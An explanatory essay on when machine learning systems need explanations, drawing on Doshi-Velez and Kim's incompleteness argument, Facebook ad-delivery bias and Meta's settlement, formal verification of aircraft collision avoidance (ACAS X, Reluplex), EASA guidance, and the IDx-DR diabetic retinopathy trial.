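# When a machine learning system needs an explanation and when it does not

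## What an explanation is and why incomplete problems call for one

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily put into rules, such as reading handwriting, and tasks with more data than anyone could go through. One drawback is that the finished program may be a mass of numbers that nobody, including its makers, can follow. In this field, an explanation is an account of why such a system gave a particular output, or of how it works in general, in terms the person receiving it can understand.

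Some laws require reasons for certain automated decisions, however accurate the system is. Many other systems run every day without any explanation, including a few whose mistakes could kill someone. Computer scientists, regulators and courts have used different criteria to decide which systems need an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) makes the much-discussed proposal that a system needs one when the people who built it could not completely state the problem they wanted it to solve.

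### A small example

Suppose a job site emails vacancies to its subscribers and wants to predict who will open a given email. It has records of 10,000 past emails. Each record holds a few facts about the recipient (job pages visited that week, whether they opened the previous email) and whether they opened this one. Training is an automatic search for numerical settings whose predictions fit 8,000 of those records, and it produces a trained model. The search minimises a number called the objective, or loss, such as the average gap between the predicted chance of an opening and what the recipient did. The engineers keep the other 2,000 records out of the search and run the trained model on them afterwards. The share it predicts correctly, called the test accuracy, shows whether the model learned something general or just memorised its examples.

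Now suppose the model is a simple formula that starts from 20%, adds 5 points for each job page visited, and adds 30 points if the recipient opened the previous email. This is an interpretable model, because anyone can read how each input affects the output. A neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of arithmetic with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, might predict openings better, but it is a black box, meaning that nobody can follow how it reaches its output. A simple formula is also a black box to everyone else if its owner keeps it secret. Engineers who want to explain a black box usually apply a second method after training. For example, they might change one input at a time and record how far the output moves. The result, perhaps that the previous email mattered most for this recipient, is a post-hoc explanation. Because it comes from outside the model, it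 may not match what the model computes, a problem the simple formula doesn't have. The degree to which it does match is called its faithfulness.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that a formula with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree (a long chain of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also distinguished several things people mean by understanding a model. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part stands for something recognisable, or only that the training procedure provably settles on a single solution.

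Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers a model's general behaviour, and a local explanation covers one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected global explanations to suit scientists and people looking for bias, and local ones to suit somebody who wants a justification for a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan application.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model is not an explanation of the world. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts who will catch flu. Vaccination may appear in it to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. An explanation can accurately describe how either version computes its predictions without establishing what the vaccine does.

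### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations help when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Besides accuracy, people may want a system to be safe or not to discriminate. Engineers can train and test for such a goal if they can express it as a number to measure or a condition to check. But nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory, and engineers can neither optimise nor evaluate what they cannot specify. A person may still recognise a bad reason on seeing one, so an explanation of the system's reasoning lets somebody check it against the goals left out of the objective.

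Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap in the problem statement incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors. The estimate may be well off, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and plan around that. The job site's test accuracy of 80% on 2,000 records is uncertain in the same way, with a margin of about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. Calculating margins of error will not reveal whether the site is sending its warehouse vacancies almost entirely to men.

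A little notation makes the difference exact. Write L(f) for the loss that engineers measure for a model f, and C(f) for the average cost, in the same units, that people care about once the model is in use. The two differ by some gap G(f):

C(f) = L(f) + G(f)

If someone can show that G(f) is at most some number ε, then C(f) is at most L(f) + ε, so a low measured loss provides a useful guarantee. The missile engineers are in this situation. In an incomplete problem, nobody can justify any value of ε. Training lowers L but does not limit G, and it may even raise G if the easiest way to lower the loss involves something people object to.

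The gap can arise because L measures the wrong quantity. Suppose the job site tries two models, each of which picks 1,000 subscribers to email about a warehouse vacancy. One picks 500 men and 500 women, and the other picks 900 men and 100 women. Their predictions fit the test records equally well, and 600 people open the email in each case. Both models therefore have the same L, but their C differs for anyone who thinks women should hear about warehouse jobs. Since one value of L goes with two values of C, C cannot be calculated from L alone. The number of emails opened is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the site, or society, wants.

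The gap can also open because L measures the right quantity on the wrong cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases engineers trained or tested a system on and those it handles in use. Suppose a share s of the cases in use are of a kind missing from the test set, and the loss on any single case is at most M. The average loss in use is then at most (1 − s)L + sM. With L at 0.01, M at 1 and s at 5%, this bound is about 0.06, six times the measured loss. If nobody knows s, engineers can't calculate the bound, and the problem is again incomplete.

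Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the idea with five scenarios. In scientific work the goal is knowledge, and nobody can completely state what knowledge is, so scientists ask for explanations that they can turn into it. In safety, a complex system faces too many situations for engineers to test it from end to end or flag every bad output in advance. In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and even a careful designer can miss a bias that nobody had thought of, such as the gender stereotypes that researchers noticed only afterwards in word embeddings (numerical representations of words learned from text). The fourth scenario is mismatched objectives, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. The fifth is a trade-off between two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, where people may have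 to decide case by case.

Of these scenarios, safety, ethics and mismatched objectives provide most of the support for the argument. The scientific scenario is close to true by definition, since anyone who wants understanding wants an explanation. In the trade-off scenario, both goals may be fully specified, but the rate at which people would exchange one for the other is missing, and explaining how the model works does not supply it.

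The argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that the explanation is faithful and that the person reading it would spot the flaw. Even if both are true, an explanation may not be the only remedy. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one of the ways to make the effects of such gaps visible. They also mention that privacy and fairness researchers had turned some of their criteria into formal definitions, and could then do rigorous work without interpretability. So anyone facing an incomplete problem can also try to complete it, or measure what was left out.

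### Who is asking, and for what

Lipton had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. He wrote that demand for interpretability arises when a model's formal objective doesn't match the real consequences of using it. A hiring algorithm, for example, should weigh productivity, ethics and legality, but engineers can usually optimise only productivity. Lipton was more sceptical of the demand itself, though. In the research literature, he found people asking for interpretability for several distinct reasons, often without saying which.

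Some people who asked for interpretability wanted trust. Lipton observed that if trust means confidence that the model performs well, demonstrated accuracy should be enough and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, it depends on which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got them right. Others wanted hints about causes, which they would still have to test by experiment. Others worried about transfer to new conditions, as with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Others wanted useful information for a human decision-maker, which a diagnosis model can give by pointing to similar past cases without revealing how it works internally. The last group wanted to know whether decisions were fair. A method that satisfies one of these groups may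 be useless to another, so no one can check the claim that a system "needs an explanation" without knowing what the explanation is for.

One objection to the incompleteness argument is that the need for an explanation seems to depend on the person asking as much as on the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a mild version of this. They suggest that a user's expertise and available time affect what kind of explanation will help, since a bedside decision leaves seconds and an inquiry into discrimination may leave hours. The stronger version is that whether a problem is incomplete at all depends on whose interests C includes. In the job-site example, the owner may care only about openings, in which case C is the same as L and the problem is complete for the owner, though it remains incomplete for a woman who never receives the warehouse vacancy.

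The argument can still hold, but anyone who calls a problem complete has to say for whom it is complete. In some areas the law has already decided this. United States federal law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit, so in those areas harm to the excluded person counts, whatever the company thinks of it.

### Ad servers and the first exemption

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Validation means showing by measurement, on relevant cases, that a system performs well enough for a stated purpose. The two authors name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that need no explanation. They do not say which condition each one meets,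 but ad servers, which choose the advertisements people see online, most naturally meet the first because one badly chosen advertisement does little harm.

Two years later, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) unintentionally tested that in *Discrimination through optimization*, a study of how Facebook delivers ads. An advertiser supplies the ad and picks an audience. Each time someone in that audience could see an ad, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the ads competing for that person. The winner depends partly on money and partly on Facebook's prediction of how relevant the ad is to the person. The researchers had no access to the auction or prediction systems. They bought hundreds of ads as ordinary customers, spending over $8,500, and read the delivery statistics that Facebook gives its advertisers.

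They advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience, at the same time, with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. (Facebook does not report race, so they used public voter records to build audiences in which a recipient's location indicated race.) The audiences for housing ads also varied, from about 51% Black to over 72%, despite identical targeting. Because all the job ads were competing for the same people at the same moment, the differences had to come from the content of the ads rather than from rival advertisers.

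An experiment by Ali and colleagues provided a partial explanation. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that a viewer saw a blank white square. When the ads targeted every user in the country, Facebook still delivered the masculine pictures to an audience that was roughly 60% men and the feminine ones to an audience that was roughly 45% men, much as it did with the visible versions. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so software must have been classifying the images and steering the ads accordingly. An outsider can therefore sometimes learn something about a black box's general behaviour by experiment. But Ali and colleagues said they did not know how the classifier worked, could not tell which features of their job ads caused the skew, and could not generalise to job ads as a whole.

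The result is a problem for the first exemption. A single misplaced ad is trivial, but the consequence that matters is a pattern across many people, which nobody can see by looking at one output. A local explanation would not have helped either, because a woman who never saw the lumber ad had no output to ask about and no way of knowing that she had missed anything. "No significant consequences" is a factual claim that somebody has to check, and in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim simply asserted it.

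It is also a problem for the stronger reading of their main argument, because counting exposed the gap, and nobody needed an explanation of the model to find the skew. But Ali and colleagues knew what to count because civil rights law and earlier reporting had already pointed to sex and race. An audit can't count a harm that nobody has thought to name, and an explanation might still reveal something in that case.

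### What a written specification left out

The United States sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads in June 2022 and settled immediately. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). More importantly, Meta had to build a system to reduce the differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. In effect, the settlement added a requirement that had been missing from the problem statement.

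The measure they agreed on compares each group's share of the eligible audience (weighted by how many ads of any kind its members had recently seen) with its share of the times the ad appeared. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and men get 40% of the showings and women 60%, the variance is 10%. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets of at most 10% variance by sex for 91.7% of housing ads and by estimated race for 81.0%, with court oversight through 27 June 2026. The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta had met its targets for May to August 2024.

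None of this required Meta to explain its ad delivery model. Meta added another learned component on top of it that raises or lowers bids to correct the shares, and outsiders know little about how that component works.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, then asked whether meeting the targets helps people. Some of their objections follow from the published terms alone. The targets are based on how often an ad is shown, not how many people see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman scores as perfectly balanced. Every ad above a minimum size counts equally, so Meta could meet the targets without correcting the biggest ones. Using political ads as a stand-in, they calculated that skipping the largest 19% would leave 78.9% of all showings uncorrected. The terms allow this, but the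 study did not show that Meta does it.

They also ran 36 paired tests, showing each ad with and without the correction. The correction worked by its own measure. In all 18 relevant pairs, variance by race was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a given number of people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both groups compared saw the ad less with the correction than without it. When the same ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55 to 60% Black, compared with 43 to 44% under the housing label and 60 to 65% with no correction. Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, with no binding targets, and it apparently changed the audience for those ads much less.

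The settlement created a new gap between L and C. It replaced a measure that ignored fairness with one that included a version of it, but the new measure left out how many people hear about a home at all. The higher cost was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried a different method, based on splitting an ad's budget, that outsiders could understand and that reached more people in every group for less money than Meta's system.

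Later cases have mostly relied on outside measurement as well. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed job ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. Dotto, reporting for CNN, writes that the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira reports that the institute accepted research by the campaign group Global Witness as enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's Defender of Rights made a similar finding about job ads in October 2025, and that Meta disputes it.

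A case in Washington, D.C., over ads for colleges does involve explanation, but for a different reason. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, though nobody has yet proved the allegations. Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, writes in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that the judge treated a failure to disclose accurately how the ad system works as a possible deceptive trade practice. On that theory, Meta would owe its users an accurate global account of the service because they are its customers, whether or not the account helped anyone find the skew.

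Postal code sorting is a much better example of a system that needs no explanation. The sender wrote particular digits on the envelope, so every output has a right answer that a clerk can check. The share of misread codes is very nearly the share of letters that go astray, which is what people care about. Each mistake does little harm and is usually noticed when the letter turns up in the wrong town. A good overall error rate could still hide a problem, such as slower post for people who learned to write abroad because the machine reads their handwriting badly. But a postal service that suspected this could sort a sample of envelopes by style of handwriting and count the errors in each group. An ad server's errors can't be counted this way, because nobody wrote down beforehand who ought to see an ad for a lumberjack job.

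## Aircraft collision avoidance checked against a written safety condition

Engineers specified in advance what an aircraft collision avoidance system must prevent. They define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Any flight path either meets that condition or doesn't, and everyone aboard wants to avoid it. Of the three systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt from explanation, this is the hardest test of their exemption for well-validated systems, because it is the only one whose mistakes could kill hundreds of people.

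They list collision avoidance among systems that compute their output without human intervention. On airliners that output is advice to a pilot, so the description is accurate about the computation but can wrongly suggest that the software takes over the controls. The older system, TCAS, is compulsory on all large passenger aircraft. Its successor, ACAS X, is a complete redesign led by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe both as giving the pilot only vertical instructions, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or not to descend. If both aircraft carry a system, the two pilots can get coordinated instructions.

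### A table computed from probabilities

The designers of TCAS worked from the geometry of flight paths, while ACAS X starts from a Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions one step at a time when their results are uncertain. The model lists the possible states (the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and any advice already in force) and actions (the possible advisories, including none). It also includes the probability of each next state, based on how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A near-collision carries a high penalty, and each advisory carries a low one because it disrupts the flight.

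Dynamic programming finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards. At the end of an encounter the cost is plain, because the aircraft either had a near-collision or didn't. One step earlier, the expected cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onwards, which the program has already calculated. The sum runs over every possible next state. The program sets V(s) to the smallest Q(s, a) and steps back again.

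Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 100 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.5 without the advisory and 1.1 with it, so the system does not issue one. If the chances are 10% and 2%, the expected penalties are 10 and 3, so the system issues the advisory. The optimisation trades risk against nuisance, and a table that is best on average can still contain dangerous advice for a particular encounter.

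The finished scores go into a table that the aircraft's computer consults in flight. Most real situations fall between entries, so the computer interpolates. With 120 feet of vertical separation, for instance, it blends the scores stored for 100 and 150 feet, giving more weight to those for 100 feet. It interpolates across every other measurement at the same time. It then sometimes adjusts the result for things the table leaves out, such as the ground.

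A program filled in this table without learning from examples, so the table is not machine learning in the same sense as the job site's model. But as with that model, nobody can read through the table to see whether its advice is sound.

### Proving which advice is safe

Jeannin and colleagues, who worked with the ACAS X developers, determined where the other aircraft (the "intruder") must be for each advisory to be safe if the pilot follows it. They call this a safe region. They could not try to prove that near-collisions never happen, because two aircraft may already be so close that no manoeuvre would help.

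The calculation uses school physics. Let v₀ be the aircraft's current climb rate, v the advised rate and a the aircraft's acceleration as the pilot responds. After t seconds the aircraft has risen by v₀t + at²/2 if it is still accelerating, or by vt − (v − v₀)²/(2a) if it has reached v.

Suppose an airliner is flying level and its pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the airliner reaches the advised rate, its height gain after t seconds is 25t − 39 feet, so it has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder at the same initial height is flying level and closing at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe as long as the intruder starts more than about 5,000 feet away. If the pilot responds three seconds late, and may accelerate the wrong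 way at a third of gravity during the delay, the climb takes about 17 seconds and the safe distance grows to about 14,000 feet.

The researchers wrote the safe regions as formulas covering any combination of speeds and distances. They then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof), to prove that the aircraft always stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically if the intruder starts in the safe region for the current advisory and every later advisory also passes this test when the system issues it. They also proved that a formula about every future moment was equivalent to a simpler one describing the region's boundary, which a computer could use to check any table entry with a little arithmetic.

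The team did this for the whole grid. It has 187 directions and 37 speeds of relative horizontal motion, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 vertical separations, and 33 states recording the current advisory and whether the pilot seems to be following it:

187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of these points, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice could lead to a near-collision even though a better advisory was available. The other 97.7% include the points where no advisory could be made safe.

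Ordinary testing could not have done this. Programmers often aim to run at least one test for each path through a program, but here the program nearly always follows the same path, looking up the scores and interpolating, and the data determine the decisions. Neighbouring entries may differ arbitrarily, so a good result at one point proves nothing about the next. Testing one point per second would take more than 20,000 years, and each test would follow only one of infinitely many ways the flight could continue.

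### What one counterexample led to

In one counterexample, the airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, descending at 3,000 feet per minute and closing horizontally at 180 feet per second. If neither aircraft maneuvers, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. By the time they are within 500 feet horizontally, the airliner is over 700 feet higher.

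The table advised "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off in about six seconds, some 155 feet above the starting height, while the intruder keeps descending. After about 22 seconds the intruder is almost directly underneath, with about 67 feet between them, a near-collision in a crossing that would have been safe without the advisory.

Inspection of the table showed that a major cause of the error was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers were still improving when the study appeared. To repair the table, engineers therefore needed a limited explanation of why it went wrong in this encounter. The safety check showed them where to look among its 648 billion entries.

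In other counterexamples, the system gave no advisory when one was needed. In one, the intruder was 17,500 feet away but would be within 500 feet horizontally in about seven seconds. By the time the system gave an advisory and the pilot responded, it was too late.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers only encounters that meet the model's assumptions. Both aircraft fly straight courses, and the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed. There is only one intruder, and it has no collision avoidance system of its own. The sensors are perfect, and the pilot obeys within the stated delay. Jeannin and colleagues point out that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That is a fair defence of the model, but the theorem doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

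Some simplifications make the system look worse than it is. The model assumes that the pilot follows each advisory indefinitely, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second and would have corrected its advisory in many of the counterexamples. The 2.3% also counts every grid point once, however rarely aircraft reach it, so it does not approximate an accident rate.

Other limits of the comparison left some cases unchecked. It covered the grid points but not the spaces between them, where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. It also left out the adjustments that the computer makes in flight for the ground or for coordination with another aircraft. The safe regions apply to those cases too, but in 2015 the team had only planned to check them.

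The written condition also doesn't cover how disruptive the alerts are. Pilots want few unnecessary alerts, and they don't want to hear "climb" and then "descend" a moment later. A system that interrupted every flight might do very well on the 500-foot and 100-foot test. The designers penalized advisories for this reason, but no theorem establishes that they chose the right penalty.

Even so, engineers can work on each assumption in this list, which they can't do with a gap they don't know about. An explanation of the table would not remove any of these assumptions.

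### A neural network in place of the table

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores in less than 3 megabytes. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network uses five numbers describing the encounter to score five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

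The networks are black boxes, and they respond to a continuous range of inputs, so testing can't cover every input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that this can't rule out faults between the tested cases. They wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that can rule out such faults.

Each network has 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Suppose someone wants to prove that a toy network with two units, whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive or zero, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero, so the network outputs x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x, so the network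 outputs −x. Neither output can exceed 1 in this range, so checking two cases proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

In a larger network, fixing every unit as on or off likewise leaves only linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

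Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" units. It searches for an input that would violate the property, temporarily letting a unit's input and output disagree, and then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit, considering the "on" and "off" cases separately, only after repeated repairs to that unit. Each split also narrows the values that other units can take, which may force them on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed no further splits after splitting about 10% of the units. If the search eliminates every case, the property holds. Otherwise, Reluplex produces an input that violates it.

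The researchers tested ten properties. Six held on every network tested, including two stating that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It held on 41 networks, after more than four days of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also ran out of time checking whether one network ever advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation.

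The remaining two properties failed. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The requirement was therefore a mistake in the specification, or at least not something anyone really wanted. The other failure revealed a real fault in a network, which disagreed with the original table on at least one input. Simulations had also shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

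Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct, because the program used rounded arithmetic for speed. It included checks to keep the errors small.

A larger problem is that each property concerns a single output. One of the two about an intruder ahead covers an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, approaching nearly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second. The network rightly doesn't call this clear of conflict, but by then a turn of three degrees per second won't make much difference. Avoiding a collision depends on the advice over the preceding minute. Each turn changes the positions that the network receives next, and each advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so a series of individually reasonable outputs might still lead to a collision. Katz and colleagues left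 for future work the task of combining their method with the safe regions to prove that following the advice avoids collisions.

Jeannin and colleagues had suggested using the safe regions more directly, by checking each advisory in flight and replacing any that fails. This should work as well for a network as for a table, since the check needs only the advisory and the positions and speeds of the aircraft. It would still rely on all the same assumptions about straight flight and good sensors, and it could not help when no safe advisory exists.

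Network size also limits verification. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the computation Reluplex needs as growing exponentially with network size, so it can verify limited regions but not agreement with an entire table. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for formal verification at a few thousand neurons, though this is a passing remark rather than a measurement.

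There is probably no single limit on the size of network that can be verified, because the difficulty depends as much on what is being checked as on the network. Katz and colleagues could not settle the strong-turn property over a very large range of inputs, even though the network had only 300 units. Yet they could often prove within a minute that tiny changes to one input would not alter the advice, since most units then stay on or stay off. A claim that a large network has been verified may therefore mean very little unless we know the range of inputs checked.

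### What the European regulator proposes

The March 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". EASA doesn't accept a general exemption for systems that perform well. The guidance defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

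The guidance says developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need detailed information about a model's inner workings to find errors and bias, learn where the model stops being reliable, support certification, and reconstruct accidents. It says pilots and air traffic controllers need simpler information that helps them anticipate the system, understand its actions and trust it.

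The ACAS X work supports the demand for explanations for engineers, who had to find out why the table gave bad advice. The case for explaining each advisory to the pilot is weaker. Under the safety model, the pilot has at most five seconds to begin responding to a first instruction and three to begin responding to a stronger one. Nobody can weigh expected costs in that time, and a pilot who tried would use up the margin that makes the advice safe. Training in how the system generally behaves seems more useful, and EASA's definition allows this because it refers to information provided at an appropriate time.

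The guidance also calls for learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new data. It applies to systems containing machine learning models, so it would clearly cover the ACAS Xu networks but probably not a table filled in by dynamic programming, even if the two gave identical advice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which applies the guidance to a collision avoidance system compressed into neural networks, notes that regulators have not yet said which tools or methods developers should use to meet the guidance's objectives.

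EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it responded to the European Union's AI Act with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's main elements, alongside robustness and human oversight. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

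In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that month, EASA (2026) said the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also suggested that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. The reasoning for checking each advisory against a safe region is similar, although EASA was writing about organisations' tools, not collision avoidance.

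Halldale reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions. EASA is meanwhile preparing for operations without a pilot present. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third version of its guidance, which extends to advanced automation whose human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. With nobody in the cockpit, only engineers, certifiers and investigators would receive explanations, and they have more than five seconds to read them.

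## Screening for eye disease and breast cancer on the strength of clinical trials

Doctors have no formula for recognising disease in a photograph of the eye or an X-ray of the breast, so nobody can prove that a program reads these images correctly. Researchers can instead run the program on many patients, find out by other means which of them are ill, and count the mistakes. They have done this unusually carefully for an eye test that works without an eye doctor, and for software used to decide how many radiologists need to look at a mammogram.

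### An eye test with no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This disease, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The program IDx-DR lets an ordinary doctor's office do the test. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the program gives a result within seconds. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, if the program detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should come back in 12 months.

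*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices in the United States. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the system after four hours of training. A certified photographer then photographed the same patients' eyes with a wide-field camera, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed depth, and also scanned the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without knowing the system's results.

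IDx, the company that makes the program, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the program before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing it or the results until the data were final. The researchers also set the pass marks in advance, with advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. For the program to pass, the data had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers hoped for a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%.

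The program flagged 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. That range is well above 75%, but the true sensitivity could still be a little below 85%.

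Those figures exclude some patients. The program rejected the photographs of 33 people as too poor to judge, and ten of those people had the disease. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated sensitivity assuming the program was wrong about all 40 and got 80.7%, still above the minimum.

An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower sensitivity in the trial, where novices took the photographs and the patients were more typical of people with diabetes. The trial's experts also had wide, three-dimensional pictures, which could show them swelling that a flat photograph may not. In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same flat pictures as the program, so both could miss the same disease without anyone noticing. The program would miss three in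 every hundred people with the disease at its laboratory sensitivity and thirteen at its trial sensitivity.

The chance that a particular result is right depends partly on how common the disease is, so the trial figures don't give it directly. In the trial, 238 people tested positive and 173 of them, or 73%, had the disease. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the program would correctly flag about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 84 of the other 900, so only about half of its positive results would be right.

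### What the regulator authorised

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, this was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency had allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image. The FDA put it in class II, its middle category of risk, and required special controls, including clinical performance testing and software checks to address the risk of false positives.

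IDx-DR is less of a black box to its makers than many image-reading programs. It has separate detectors for particular kinds of damage, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and most of them are neural networks trained separately. Another learned component combines their outputs into a decision. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias, because doctors look for the same signs of damage in patients of every race. They also found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on accuracy, although 198 people with the disease are rather few for comparing groups. The doctor's office receives only the final result, and the company keeps its source code secret.

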